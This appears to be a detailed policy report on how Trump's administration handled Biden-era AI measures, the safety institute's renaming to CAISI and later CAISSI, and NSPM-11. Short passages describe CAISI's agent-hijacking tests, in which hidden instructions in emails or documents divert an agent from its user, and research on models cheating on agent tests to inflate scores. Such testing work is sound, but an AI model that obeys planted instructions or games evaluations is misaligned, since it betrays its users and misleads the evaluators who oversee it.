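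On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He told his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Order 14110 and have the agencies suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of keeping the United States dominant in AI. He gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and his advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan.

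The review covered only work done under the revoked order. Of the seven smaller measures, only a proposed rule on reporting by AI developers and the guidance on buying AI came under that order. The other five had separate legal foundations, so Trump's officials had to decide about each individually.

### The two measures that depended on Order 14110

BIS had proposed the reporting rule on 11 September 2024. It would have made the reporting duty in Order 14110 permanent. Companies would have had to report quarterly on any training run above the order's threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months, and on computing clusters that had very fast connections and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second.

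The comment period closed on 11 October, and BIS did not finish the rule in the roughly three months before Biden left office. The revocation of Order 14110 then ended the presidential instruction to collect the reports. The proposed rule had no legal force, so nobody had to repeal it. Any president can still give the instruction again under the Defense Production Act, the law behind the reporting duty.

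M-24-18, the budget office's September 2024 guidance on buying AI, required agencies to write risk management into their contracts for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and to avoid depending on a single supplier. Most of these requirements applied to tenders from 23 March 2025. The budget office replaced the guidance with M-25-22 on 3 April, so the old requirements covered new tenders for less than two weeks.

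M-25-22 reversed less of Biden's memorandum than the speed of its replacement suggests. The budget office kept the warnings about dependence on one supplier and the requirement that contracts bar vendors from training their commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It merged Biden's two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact" AI, and told agencies to prefer American products. Procurement officers who had prepared for the first memorandum could have reused much of that work for the second.

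### The two executive orders of January 2025

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, on AI data centres, six days before he left office. It followed from the memorandum's request for faster permits. The Defense and Energy departments had to find federal land to lease to companies for very large data centres, and the companies had to supply enough new clean power to match their use. MeriTalk reported in Trump's first week in office that he had not repealed the order.

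Trump repealed Biden's order on AI infrastructure on 23 July 2025, in Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*. The Energy Department had already identified 16 possible sites on its land, and the day after the repeal it named four of them for data centres and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Trump kept the use of federal land but dropped the clean-power condition, since he wanted gas, coal and nuclear plants to supply the data centres. Buchanan had correctly predicted in December that the new team would agree on building AI infrastructure in the United States.

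Biden signed the cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14144, two days later, on 16 January. Most of it covered the security of software that the government buys, encryption that could withstand quantum computers, and digital identity documents. Its AI provisions included a trial of AI for defending energy infrastructure, a Defense Department programme to use advanced models in cyber defence, and an instruction to make data sets available to researchers.

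Trump amended this order instead of revoking it. In Executive Order 14306, signed on 6 June 2025, he removed the energy trial and the Defense Department programme, along with the provisions on digital identity and much of the checking of software suppliers. He kept the task on data sets and told agencies to handle flaws in AI software through their normal processes for security flaws. In its fact sheet, the White House accused Biden's administration of trying to sneak unrelated matters into cybersecurity policy days before Trump took office. This is the plainest form of the charge that Biden tried to entrench his policies, but it is an odd charge to make about this order, because Trump could have revoked it entirely.

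### The investment rule

The Treasury Department's rule of 28 October 2024 prohibits some American investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and requires investors to notify the Treasury of others. Export controls can stop an American company from selling a chip to a Chinese AI developer, but they do not stop an American fund from buying a share of the developer and giving it advice and contacts.

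For AI, the rule depends on the system's purpose and how much computation was used to train it. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company that develops AI intended for military use, intelligence or mass surveillance, or a model trained with more than 10^25 operations (10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences). Below those limits but above 10^23 operations, they may invest but must notify the Treasury. These thresholds are much lower than the 10^26 operations above which Biden required American developers to report, so the rule covered models that were already common.

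The Treasury's rule on outbound investment took effect on 2 January 2025, under an order that Biden had signed in August 2023 and that Trump left in place. In February 2025 Trump announced that his administration would consider widening the restrictions. Congress could have cancelled the rule by simple majority under the Congressional Review Act, because the Treasury had issued it within the lookback period. Instead, Congress wrote the controls into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025.

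A Republican Congress wrote the programme into law eleven months after Biden left office but left the details to the Treasury. Congress added hypersonic weapons and high-performance computing to the list of technologies, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations, and Biden's rule applies in the meantime. The programme is the only one of the seven measures that a future president cannot end alone.

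### The controls on memory and chipmaking equipment

On 2 December 2024 BIS issued new controls meant to slow China's efforts to make its own AI chips. One part covers high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and feed it data quickly. Without this memory, a fast AI chip sits idle much of the time, so a Chinese company that designed a good processor but could not buy the memory would have trouble making a good AI chip.

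The other main part covers the machines that make advanced chips. Many are made outside the United States, so BIS extended its foreign direct product rule to those made with American technology or containing chips that depend on it. BIS also made clear that a software key, the code that unlocks a program, needs the same licence as the program. Otherwise a Chinese chip designer with an old copy of American design software could have kept it running by renewing the key. BIS justified these measures in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) by citing China's aim of an "independent and controllable" chip industry that could supply its military.

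BIS issued these controls as an interim final rule, as it did with the Diffusion Rule six weeks later, but gave companies much less time to comply. The deadline for the memory and equipment controls was 31 December 2024, while Biden was still president, and companies were already turning down orders by the time Trump took office. If Biden's officials wanted to leave their successors with controls already in effect, this served that aim better than the Diffusion Rule's 120-day delay. But the short deadline also has an ordinary explanation, because it gave Chinese buyers less time to stockpile.

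The Trump administration kept the export controls. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the administration was still putting pressure on Chinese chip and AI companies and had added more of them to its export blacklist in March. The category that BIS created for high-bandwidth memory was still in the regulations in November 2026, when Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) listed it among the items that a new control on data centres did not cover.

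The administration did loosen the older control on finished chips. A rule of 15 January 2026 (Federal Register 2026) made it easier to get a licence to sell H200-class chips to China. It caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller ships to American customers, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. A Chinese company could now hope to buy an American processor with memory attached, but not separate memory for its own processors. The two policies are compatible if the aim is to keep China buying American chips, roughly what Marc Andreessen had urged on Sullivan.

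### The foundry rule

Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs, and the largest is TSMC in Taiwan. They need a licence to make advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so they have to know whether a design counts as one. Until January 2025 they relied heavily on what the customer told them.

Huawei had been under strict US export controls since 2020 but got around them through another Chinese company, Sophgo. John Moolenaar (2026), the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, described the scheme in a letter to BIS. Sophgo ordered about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC as if they were for its own products, then passed them to Huawei. In October 2024, researchers at the firm TechInsights found the TSMC-made part inside Huawei's AI processors.

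At the time, BIS expected foundries to investigate any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS explained in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 16 January 2025, why this safeguard had not worked. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were fast enough to need a licence. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have a packaging company, which puts finished chips into their casings, build it into a more powerful product. The foundry often could not check, because contracts could forbid it from studying the customer's design file, and it is hard to tell a chip's performance from the file anyway.

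The new rule reversed the burden of proof. BIS now presumes that any logic chip a foundry makes with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a finer one, is an advanced AI chip. This covers many ordinary chips, including those in phones, so BIS provided three ways to overcome the presumption.

One exception depended on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. A company not on the list could count as "authorised" if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, had no parent in China or another arms-embargoed country, and gave the foundry information about itself for the foundry's quarterly reports to BIS. The foundry also had to fill in a questionnaire about the company. Warning signs included a freight company named as the final destination and a customer who seemed to be paying too much.

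The other two depend on the chip. The presumption no longer applies if the final product is confirmed to have fewer than 30 billion transistors, either by the foundry, if it packages the chip itself, or by one of 24 approved packaging companies. BIS chose the manufacturing process and the number of transistors as its tests because the factories can verify both without trusting the designer.

Companies had to comply from 31 January 2025, eleven days after the inauguration. Trump's officials left that date in place and published a correction to the rule in February, which suggests they meant to keep it. Authorised status was supposed to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, designers would keep it only if they applied to join the approved list, and only for 180 days after applying. In April 2026 BIS (2026) moved the date to 31 December. S&P Global reported that BIS needed more time to process applications,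 and quoted Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, as saying that designers in allied countries could continue without worrying that their status would expire.

The greater danger to the foundry rule was accidental, and came from BIS's announcement in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule sets out when to treat a chip as an advanced AI chip, but whether such a chip needs a licence depends on where it is going. In January, the Diffusion Rule had introduced a licence requirement for all destinations. Without that requirement, if a front company in Singapore hid its Chinese owner and ordered chips from TSMC, the foundry rule would still class them as AI chips, but TSMC would not need a licence to send them to what appeared to be a Singaporean company.

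Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee (2026), raised this with BIS in a letter of 17 July 2026. She argued that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the requirement that made the rule work, and had recreated the conditions that Huawei exploited. Writing three weeks later, Moolenaar supported the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule and described the result as an ambiguity rather than a gap. He said that, to his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the foundry rule all along.

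The two letters agree on the weakness in the law but differ on whether anyone had used it. Warren cited a Politico report that the gap "may be allowing" chips to reach China, but neither she nor Moolenaar named a case. TSMC was facing a possible $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo orders, so it was unlikely to test how far the non-enforcement announcement reached. The foundry rule therefore probably kept working for about eighteen months, partly because TSMC, the main company it bound, still feared the agency after the agency had weakened the rule.

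Moolenaar had suggested that BIS either issue guidance confirming that foundries still needed licences worldwide, or repeal the Diffusion Rule properly and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, repealed the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, and tied the controls to particular countries. Advanced AI chips now need a licence for the countries covered before 2025 and for five more where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five, buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales.

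BIS then tightened the foundry rule for designers in the same places. 이 (2026) describes the change in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in a South Korean trade newspaper. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the five countries, or in one of the groups that already needed licences, such as China and Russia, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packaging company no longer overcomes the presumption. Only the designer's own status can. A small chip company in Kuala Lumpur could previously have had a modest 10-billion-transistor chip made in Taiwan and shipped home if an approved packager confirmed the count. Now the company has to get onto the approved list, or the foundry has to apply for a licence.

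The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from setting up shell companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a design into parts small enough to stay under the transistor limit. It will also burden honest designers in those countries and their suppliers. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, including Samsung, and the newspaper expected them to lose some of this business.

For companies elsewhere, the November rule leaves all three routes open and does not bring back the worldwide requirement. Smugglers can therefore look for a country outside the five on the list. BIS allowed for this by letting the Commerce Secretary add countries, and it threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

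### The seven measures compared

| Measure | Legal form | Date | Fate | Date of fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting by frontier developers | Proposed regulation | 11 Sep 2024 | Lost its basis when Trump revoked Order 14110 | 20 Jan 2025 |
| Guidance on buying AI (M-24-18) | Agency guidance | 24 Sep 2024 | Replaced by M-25-22 | 3 Apr 2025 |
| Investment in Chinese AI | Final regulation | 28 Oct 2024 | Kept; Congress put the programme into statute and widened it | 18 Dec 2025 |
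| Memory and chipmaking equipment | Interim final rule | 2 Dec 2024 | Kept | Memory category still in the regulations in Nov 2026 |
| AI data centres (Order 14141) | Executive order | 14 Jan 2025 | Revoked and replaced by Order 14318 | 23 Jul 2025 |
| Foundry due diligence | Interim final rule | 16 Jan 2025 | Kept, then tightened for designers in certain countries | 19 Nov 2026 |
| Cybersecurity (Order 14144) | Executive order | 16 Jan 2025 | Amended by Order 14306 | 6 Jun 2025 |

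The three measures aimed at China all survived, and two became stricter. The four that dealt with AI in the United States lapsed or were replaced by Trump's own versions, although his officials reused a good deal of Biden's work in three of those.

Trump's officials seem to have kept the measures they agreed with. The three that survived were the only three regulations that had taken effect, but BIS could have repealed its two rules as abruptly as it issued them, and Congress had a quick way to cancel the Treasury's. The Diffusion Rule had the same legal form as the foundry rule and came out in the same week, yet Trump's officials gave it up within four months. The main difference is that the foundry rule mostly burdened a few chip factories and unknown customers, while the Diffusion Rule limited sales by large American companies to friendly governments.

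## The safety institute and the international network from 2025 on

The AISI lost some of its tasks when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, but it continued to exist because the Commerce Department had created it by its own decision. For more than four months, the new administration did not announce what it wanted the institute to do.

The early signs for the institute were bad. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in early February. A few days later Vice President J.D. Vance led the American delegation to the Paris summit without the institute's staff, and told the audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Later that month, press reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, recent hires with little job protection. The institute had many of them because it was barely a year old.

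### A new name and a new mandate

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). The complaint was odd because the institute could not regulate anyone and tested unreleased models only when companies let it. Carvao (2025) also found the language somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised in the same passage to hold AI systems to national security standards.

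The table compares the AISI's work in late 2024, most of it under NSM-25, with the tasks Lutnick gave CAISI.

| | AISI, late 2024 | CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing before and after release | Main government contact for testing and joint research |
| Guidance | How developers should test models and manage risks | How to measure and improve the security of AI systems; help for industry with voluntary standards |
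| Risks to test for | Cyber, biological and chemical threats; autonomous action; discrimination and loss of privacy where appropriate | "Demonstrable risks", with cyber, biological and chemical threats as examples |
| Rival countries' AI | No separate task | Compare it with American AI, track its adoption, and look for back doors and foreign influence |
| Other agencies | Collect their test results; chair the TRAINS task force | Develop and run tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
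| Other governments | Chair the Network and seek a common understanding of risks | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology; ensure US dominance of AI standards |

CAISI kept the core of the AISI's work. It would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for the dangers that had worried Biden's officials most. Lutnick dropped the tests for discrimination and privacy, as Shaw had predicted in January. His list of risks also left out autonomous action, although it was not exhaustive. The biggest changes were in foreign affairs. The AISI had worked with other governments to understand risks, while CAISI had to protect American companies from those governments' rules and study Chinese competitors.

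People who had supported the AISI were relieved. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for one of the two groups that had organised the 2024 letter to Congress, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) put more weight on the turn toward AI's commercial potential, but also expected the center to keep evaluating safety. NSM-25 remained in force for another year, so the center formally still had the tasks Biden had assigned as well as Lutnick's.

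The White House gave NIST more work in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. According to a March presentation by NIST (2026), the plan has more than 90 recommendations and names NIST in over 25 of them. Several continued the AISI's work, such as keeping national security tests up to date and helping federal agencies run their own evaluations. Others required NIST to take on new tasks: studying whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points, helping write security standards for AI data centres, and removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks.

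### The agreements and the tests

The AISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived the change of government, though CAISI renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. On 5 May 2026 CAISI, which many people had expected Trump to close, signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Reducing the safeguards makes it easier to see what a model can do, because testers otherwise have difficulty telling a refusal from an inability.

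CAISI also kept the research consortium, which had more than 290 member organisations in March 2026, slightly more than under Biden. It has since shifted the consortium's focus to innovation and adoption. The TRAINS task force continued to test models for national security risks, and one of its stated goals is to pass the findings to agencies that can use them in their work.

The institute's technical work carried on through the transition. In January 2025 it published its first experiments on agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it follows them instead of its user's. The testers built an imitation of Google's office software, had language models fill it with thousands of realistic files, and checked whether agents working there followed the hidden instructions.

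CAISI later built software to automate attacks on models. It tries many versions of an attack, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. The amount of searching needed to break a model is a measure of its security. Fixed sets of attacks often make models look safer than they are, because real attackers adapt. NIST told its advisers that the software had found strong attacks against leading models and had found Chinese models much more vulnerable than American ones.

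That comparison is useful, but the center has a stake in the result. One of its five official focus areas is shaping the international environment in favour of American AI, and a finding that Chinese agents are easy to hijack helps American companies sell their own agents. The institute published an improved version of its code for the hijacking tests, so outsiders can check at least part of the method.

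Other research had no obvious commercial use. In December 2025 CAISI described how models cheat on tests of agents to get higher scores. A tester who misses the cheating will overestimate what the model can do. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* presents the topic partly through the center's own experience. CAISI also wrote guidance on automated evaluations, the statistics of test results, and monitoring AI systems after release.

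In late 2024 the AISI published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's o1. In NIST's list of publications, the models named in CAISI's evaluations are all Chinese: several from DeepSeek, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, and then GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. Part of this difference has an innocent explanation, since anyone can test a model whose weights are public, as those of both GLM models are, while American developers share their unreleased models under agreements that keep the results confidential. However, the AISI published its evaluations despite having similar agreements.

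### The executive order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026 the administration had become more worried about advanced AI. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) attributes this mainly to Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in computer code that attackers could exploit, and to a dispute in which Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Reports of models getting around their safeguards also played a part.

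On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals mostly with cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and prioritize fixes. The order also required Homeland Security to help local authorities, rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

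Trump also ordered a system for testing frontier models, which officials had 60 days to design. It works in stages:

1. Government testers use classified benchmarks to measure how capable a model is at cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets the model.
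4. The developer and the government can choose trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators, to receive it early and strengthen their defences.

Every step for developers is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. In that respect the order is weaker than Order 14110, which required companies to report their training plans and test results. But it goes further than anything in force since Trump revoked that order, and under it the government looks at models before release, as the AISI did in 2024.

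The order does not mention CAISI. Trump put the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security in charge, and told them to consult the Commerce Department through NIST. The NSA director does not have to consult Commerce before designating a model. Biden had divided cyber testing between the AISI and the NSA, but Trump gave the most important decision to the NSA alone. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so it did not change CAISI's tests for biological and chemical dangers.

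In practice, CAISI also kept some role in the cyber work. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, expected the new assessments to build on the center's existing evaluations, and by October the center had a role in the testing framework. Outsiders cannot tell how large that role is. The White House finalised the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

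### Less publication and closer control

In the week after the order, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed claims by several people familiar with the matter that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on the abilities of leading models. Members of Congress began asking about this in August. In November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

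NIST's list shows that this is too broad. The center assessed GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 after the reported instruction. It has also published advice on preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. The draft is open for comment until 22 February 2027. As far as the list shows, the center no longer reports publicly on the leading American models, which is the reporting that matters most to people deciding whether to trust them.

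The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, was in the post by early May, when the center signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

That spring, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help run the center. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By November, former officials were saying that the center's officials reported informally to a White House office.

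Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others argue that the center will gain influence and perhaps money from being closer to the president. It needs the money, since it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. Even OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to give the center more money. But the public would not benefit from the center's greater influence if its results stayed inside the government.

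On 29 September Trump ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By 12 October CAISI had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the six tasks Lutnick set in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI" and almost no other changes.

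Presidents and secretaries could do all of this without a vote in Congress because the center apparently still has no statute of its own. NIST says Lutnick himself "re-established" it in 2025. Congress has protected it only through the budget. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a company blog post and not a strong source, reports that lawmakers rejected proposed cuts and kept the $10 million. Yearly funding can keep the center open but doesn't determine who runs it or whether the public sees its work.

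### The Network without "safety"

The Network continued its joint tests in 2025. The exercise on languages found that safeguards tended to work slightly less well in other languages than in English. The United States was not listed among the participants, but much of the work must have taken place under Biden, so its absence is weak evidence that Trump decided against taking part. Another exercise, published in July, tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyberattacks.

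In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. They renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain the coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects the group's priorities and the speed of AI development. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

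By December, the two countries that had founded the first AI safety institutes had both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick renamed the American one. American pressure may therefore not fully explain the network's new name, although the old one would certainly have been awkward for the United States.

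In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed on in San Diego. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points. Several address problems that came up in the first joint test in 2024:

- Evaluators should decide before they start what they want to find out.
- They should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test.
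- They should decide whether they are measuring a model's best possible performance or its performance in ordinary use, and set up the test accordingly.
- They should check for mistakes, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did.
- They should consider how the model performs in different languages and cultures.

The remaining points call for separate reports on each evaluation, conclusions that non-specialists can understand, and estimates of uncertainty.

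The members also listed five questions they had not agreed on. One was whether evaluators should use risk models, meaning explicit theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. In San Francisco, the same governments had agreed that a risk assessment should lead directly to measures against the risk. The two statements do not quite conflict, since some evaluations only measure general ability, but the focus had clearly moved away from risk.

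The Network met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside another machine-learning conference, and completed its first full guidance document. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as advice for independent evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep useful logs.

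Three members wrote papers on the questions left open in February. Singapore discussed how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and setting, instead of the model alone. Canada argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as data on weapons or successful jailbreaks. France advised evaluators with little money or time to ask first what decision a test will inform, then start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. The members plan to work on AI agents next.

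The United States is still a member of the Network but no longer chairs it. Its main contribution is technical. The Seoul guidance builds above all on NIST's draft on automated evaluations, so nine other governments are now starting from methods written at CAISI. NIST also publicised the Network's February list, and CAISI has continued to work directly with the British institute. This work fits Lutnick's instructions, because a country that wants to dominate international standards has good reason to draft them first.

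### Purpose and measurement

These institutions arguably survived by giving up their original purpose. Biden's officials set up the AISI to protect the public from dangerous AI, and the word "safety" in its name made that purpose clear to companies and voters. None of CAISI's five focus areas in March 2026 was about protecting the public. Three were about promoting American AI, competing with China or guarding American technology from adversaries, and the other two were about the wider adoption and secure deployment of AI.

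The case on the other side is that most of the staff's work was measurement from the start. In 2024, their first joint test examined why testers get different scores, and their report on Claude gave no verdict on its safety. The measurement work has continued, with more companies and better methods. On this view, the change of name was a small concession that let the work continue under a hostile government.

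For the first year after June 2025, this second view fits the evidence better. The center lost its tests for discrimination and privacy, but there is no sign that the AISI had published any. Since June 2026 the critics have had the stronger case, because the administration has restricted who learns the results. In 2024 anyone could read that Claude's safeguards often failed. The Network's governments, including the United States, agreed in February 2026 that evaluators should explain their methods and make their main findings easy to understand. Six months later the White House finished its framework for testing the most powerful American models and kept it secret.

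## The replacement of the national security memorandum in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, three days after his executive order on testing frontier models, Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25. NSM-25 had been in force for 88 days under Biden and 501 days under Trump. The last deadline for its tasks was 17 April 2026.

### What agencies did under NSM-25 after the inauguration

Outsiders cannot verify whether each task was completed, because NSM-25 required annual reports to the president but did not require anyone to publish them. The public evidence is scattered, and much of it concerns work that began before Trump took office.

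In late 2024 the Defense Department's AI office was writing department-wide guidance on the minimum safeguards in NSM-25 and on how to certify compliance with them (CDAO, 2024). The intelligence agencies got further. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (ODNI, 2025), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence dated three days before the inauguration, sets out that each intelligence agency's chief AI officer oversees its AI work and that a council of these officers deals with governance and risk. Trump's officials kept the directive and made only technical amendments to fit his orders of 20 January against diversity programmes.

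That directive is weaker evidence for NSM-25 than it looks, because the intelligence agencies would have needed AI rules anyway. The Director of National Intelligence is required by statute to maintain policies on how the agencies buy, build, use and share AI, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2026). Model testing also continued, first at the AISI and then at CAISI.

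Some of the memorandum's tasks are very unlikely to have survived. USAID closed in the year its first annual report was due. A committee on hiring AI experts had to send a representative to a task force that existed under Order 14110, which was later revoked. The State Department's strategy on international norms had to match that order as closely as possible, but it was due a month after the order was revoked.

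By 2026 the agencies were working from newer instructions. In January the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, gave each military department and combatant command 30 days to pick at least three AI projects to follow the department's leading ones. Its AI office would rank them by speed and impact. In March the intelligence director's office was drafting its own framework for adopting AI faster, part of a modernisation effort begun under Trump, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). Biden had also wanted faster adoption, so agencies may have done much of what NSM-25 called for, but for other reasons.

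It is even harder to tell whether anyone still applied the companion framework, which set out prohibited uses and minimum safeguards. In 2025 a speaker on Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape* counted NSM-25 among the Biden policies that were "still in place". The framework is also listed as a reference document on a Department of the Air Force web page and on the intelligence agencies' page *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*. Both pages are undated, and an old link is poor evidence that officials were following the framework. The framework required published totals of the waivers that agencies had granted, and those would be much better evidence.

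### What NSPM-11 changed

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is about six pages long, less than a third as long as NSM-25. Trump organised its policy under four headings. Agencies should adopt AI faster ("adoption"), start from commercial or open-source systems where they can ("adaptation"), make sure the systems are reliable and under government control ("assurance"), and hold commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use ("accountability").

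Section 3(f) rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance" without listing that guidance. The phrase almost certainly covers the companion framework, since NSM-25 required it. Section 3(e) directs agencies to update their own policies once new central guidance arrives, which suggests that the existing policies stay in force until then.

| Subject | NSM-25 and its framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine, some of them conditional | Censoring speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
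| Accountability | Human chain of command, with chief AI officers, governance boards and yearly lists of high-impact uses | Human chain of command |
| Testing | AISI tests unreleased models; NSA and Energy Department run classified tests; agencies test what they use | Agencies test what they use, with standard methods from the NSA and the intelligence director |
| Security of AI companies | Study foreign threats and weak points in the supply chain | Help willing companies protect their technology |
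| Computing | Government facilities, private data centres and access for universities | Secure facilities for national security agencies, and a test range |
| Hiring | Attract foreign experts; revise hiring rules | Special pay and a reserve of outside experts |
| Vendors | Open contracts to more companies | Use several vendors; leave none able to disable a system |
| Other countries | Promote norms for responsible use | Collect intelligence on foreign AI and share it with allies |

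### Prohibited uses and accountability

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objected within days that Trump had removed the safeguards and put nothing in their place. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC argued that NSPM-11 gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the rights it mentions.

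EPIC is largely right about the prohibited uses. Several of Biden's prohibitions covered conduct that might otherwise have been lawful, such as agencies using AI to infer people's emotions without a justified reason. NSPM-11 has no equivalent, and it does not mention nuclear weapons. Its surveillance ban covers only surveillance that is already unlawful or unauthorised, so it adds little to existing law. The ban on ideological bias is new, but Trump did not define the term.

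Both presidents held that a human chain of command must answer for what AI does. Biden's framework added risk assessments, independent evaluation, yearly inventories, privacy officials and whistleblower protection to help find out what had gone wrong. Trump's NSPM-11 requires testing but omits the rest. It makes commanders responsible for misuse but gives nobody a specific duty to look for it. It also defines "AI incident response" as the detection and repair of failures and attacks, but never uses the term. The definition may be left over from a longer draft, or the drafters may have needed it for the classified annex that was to follow.

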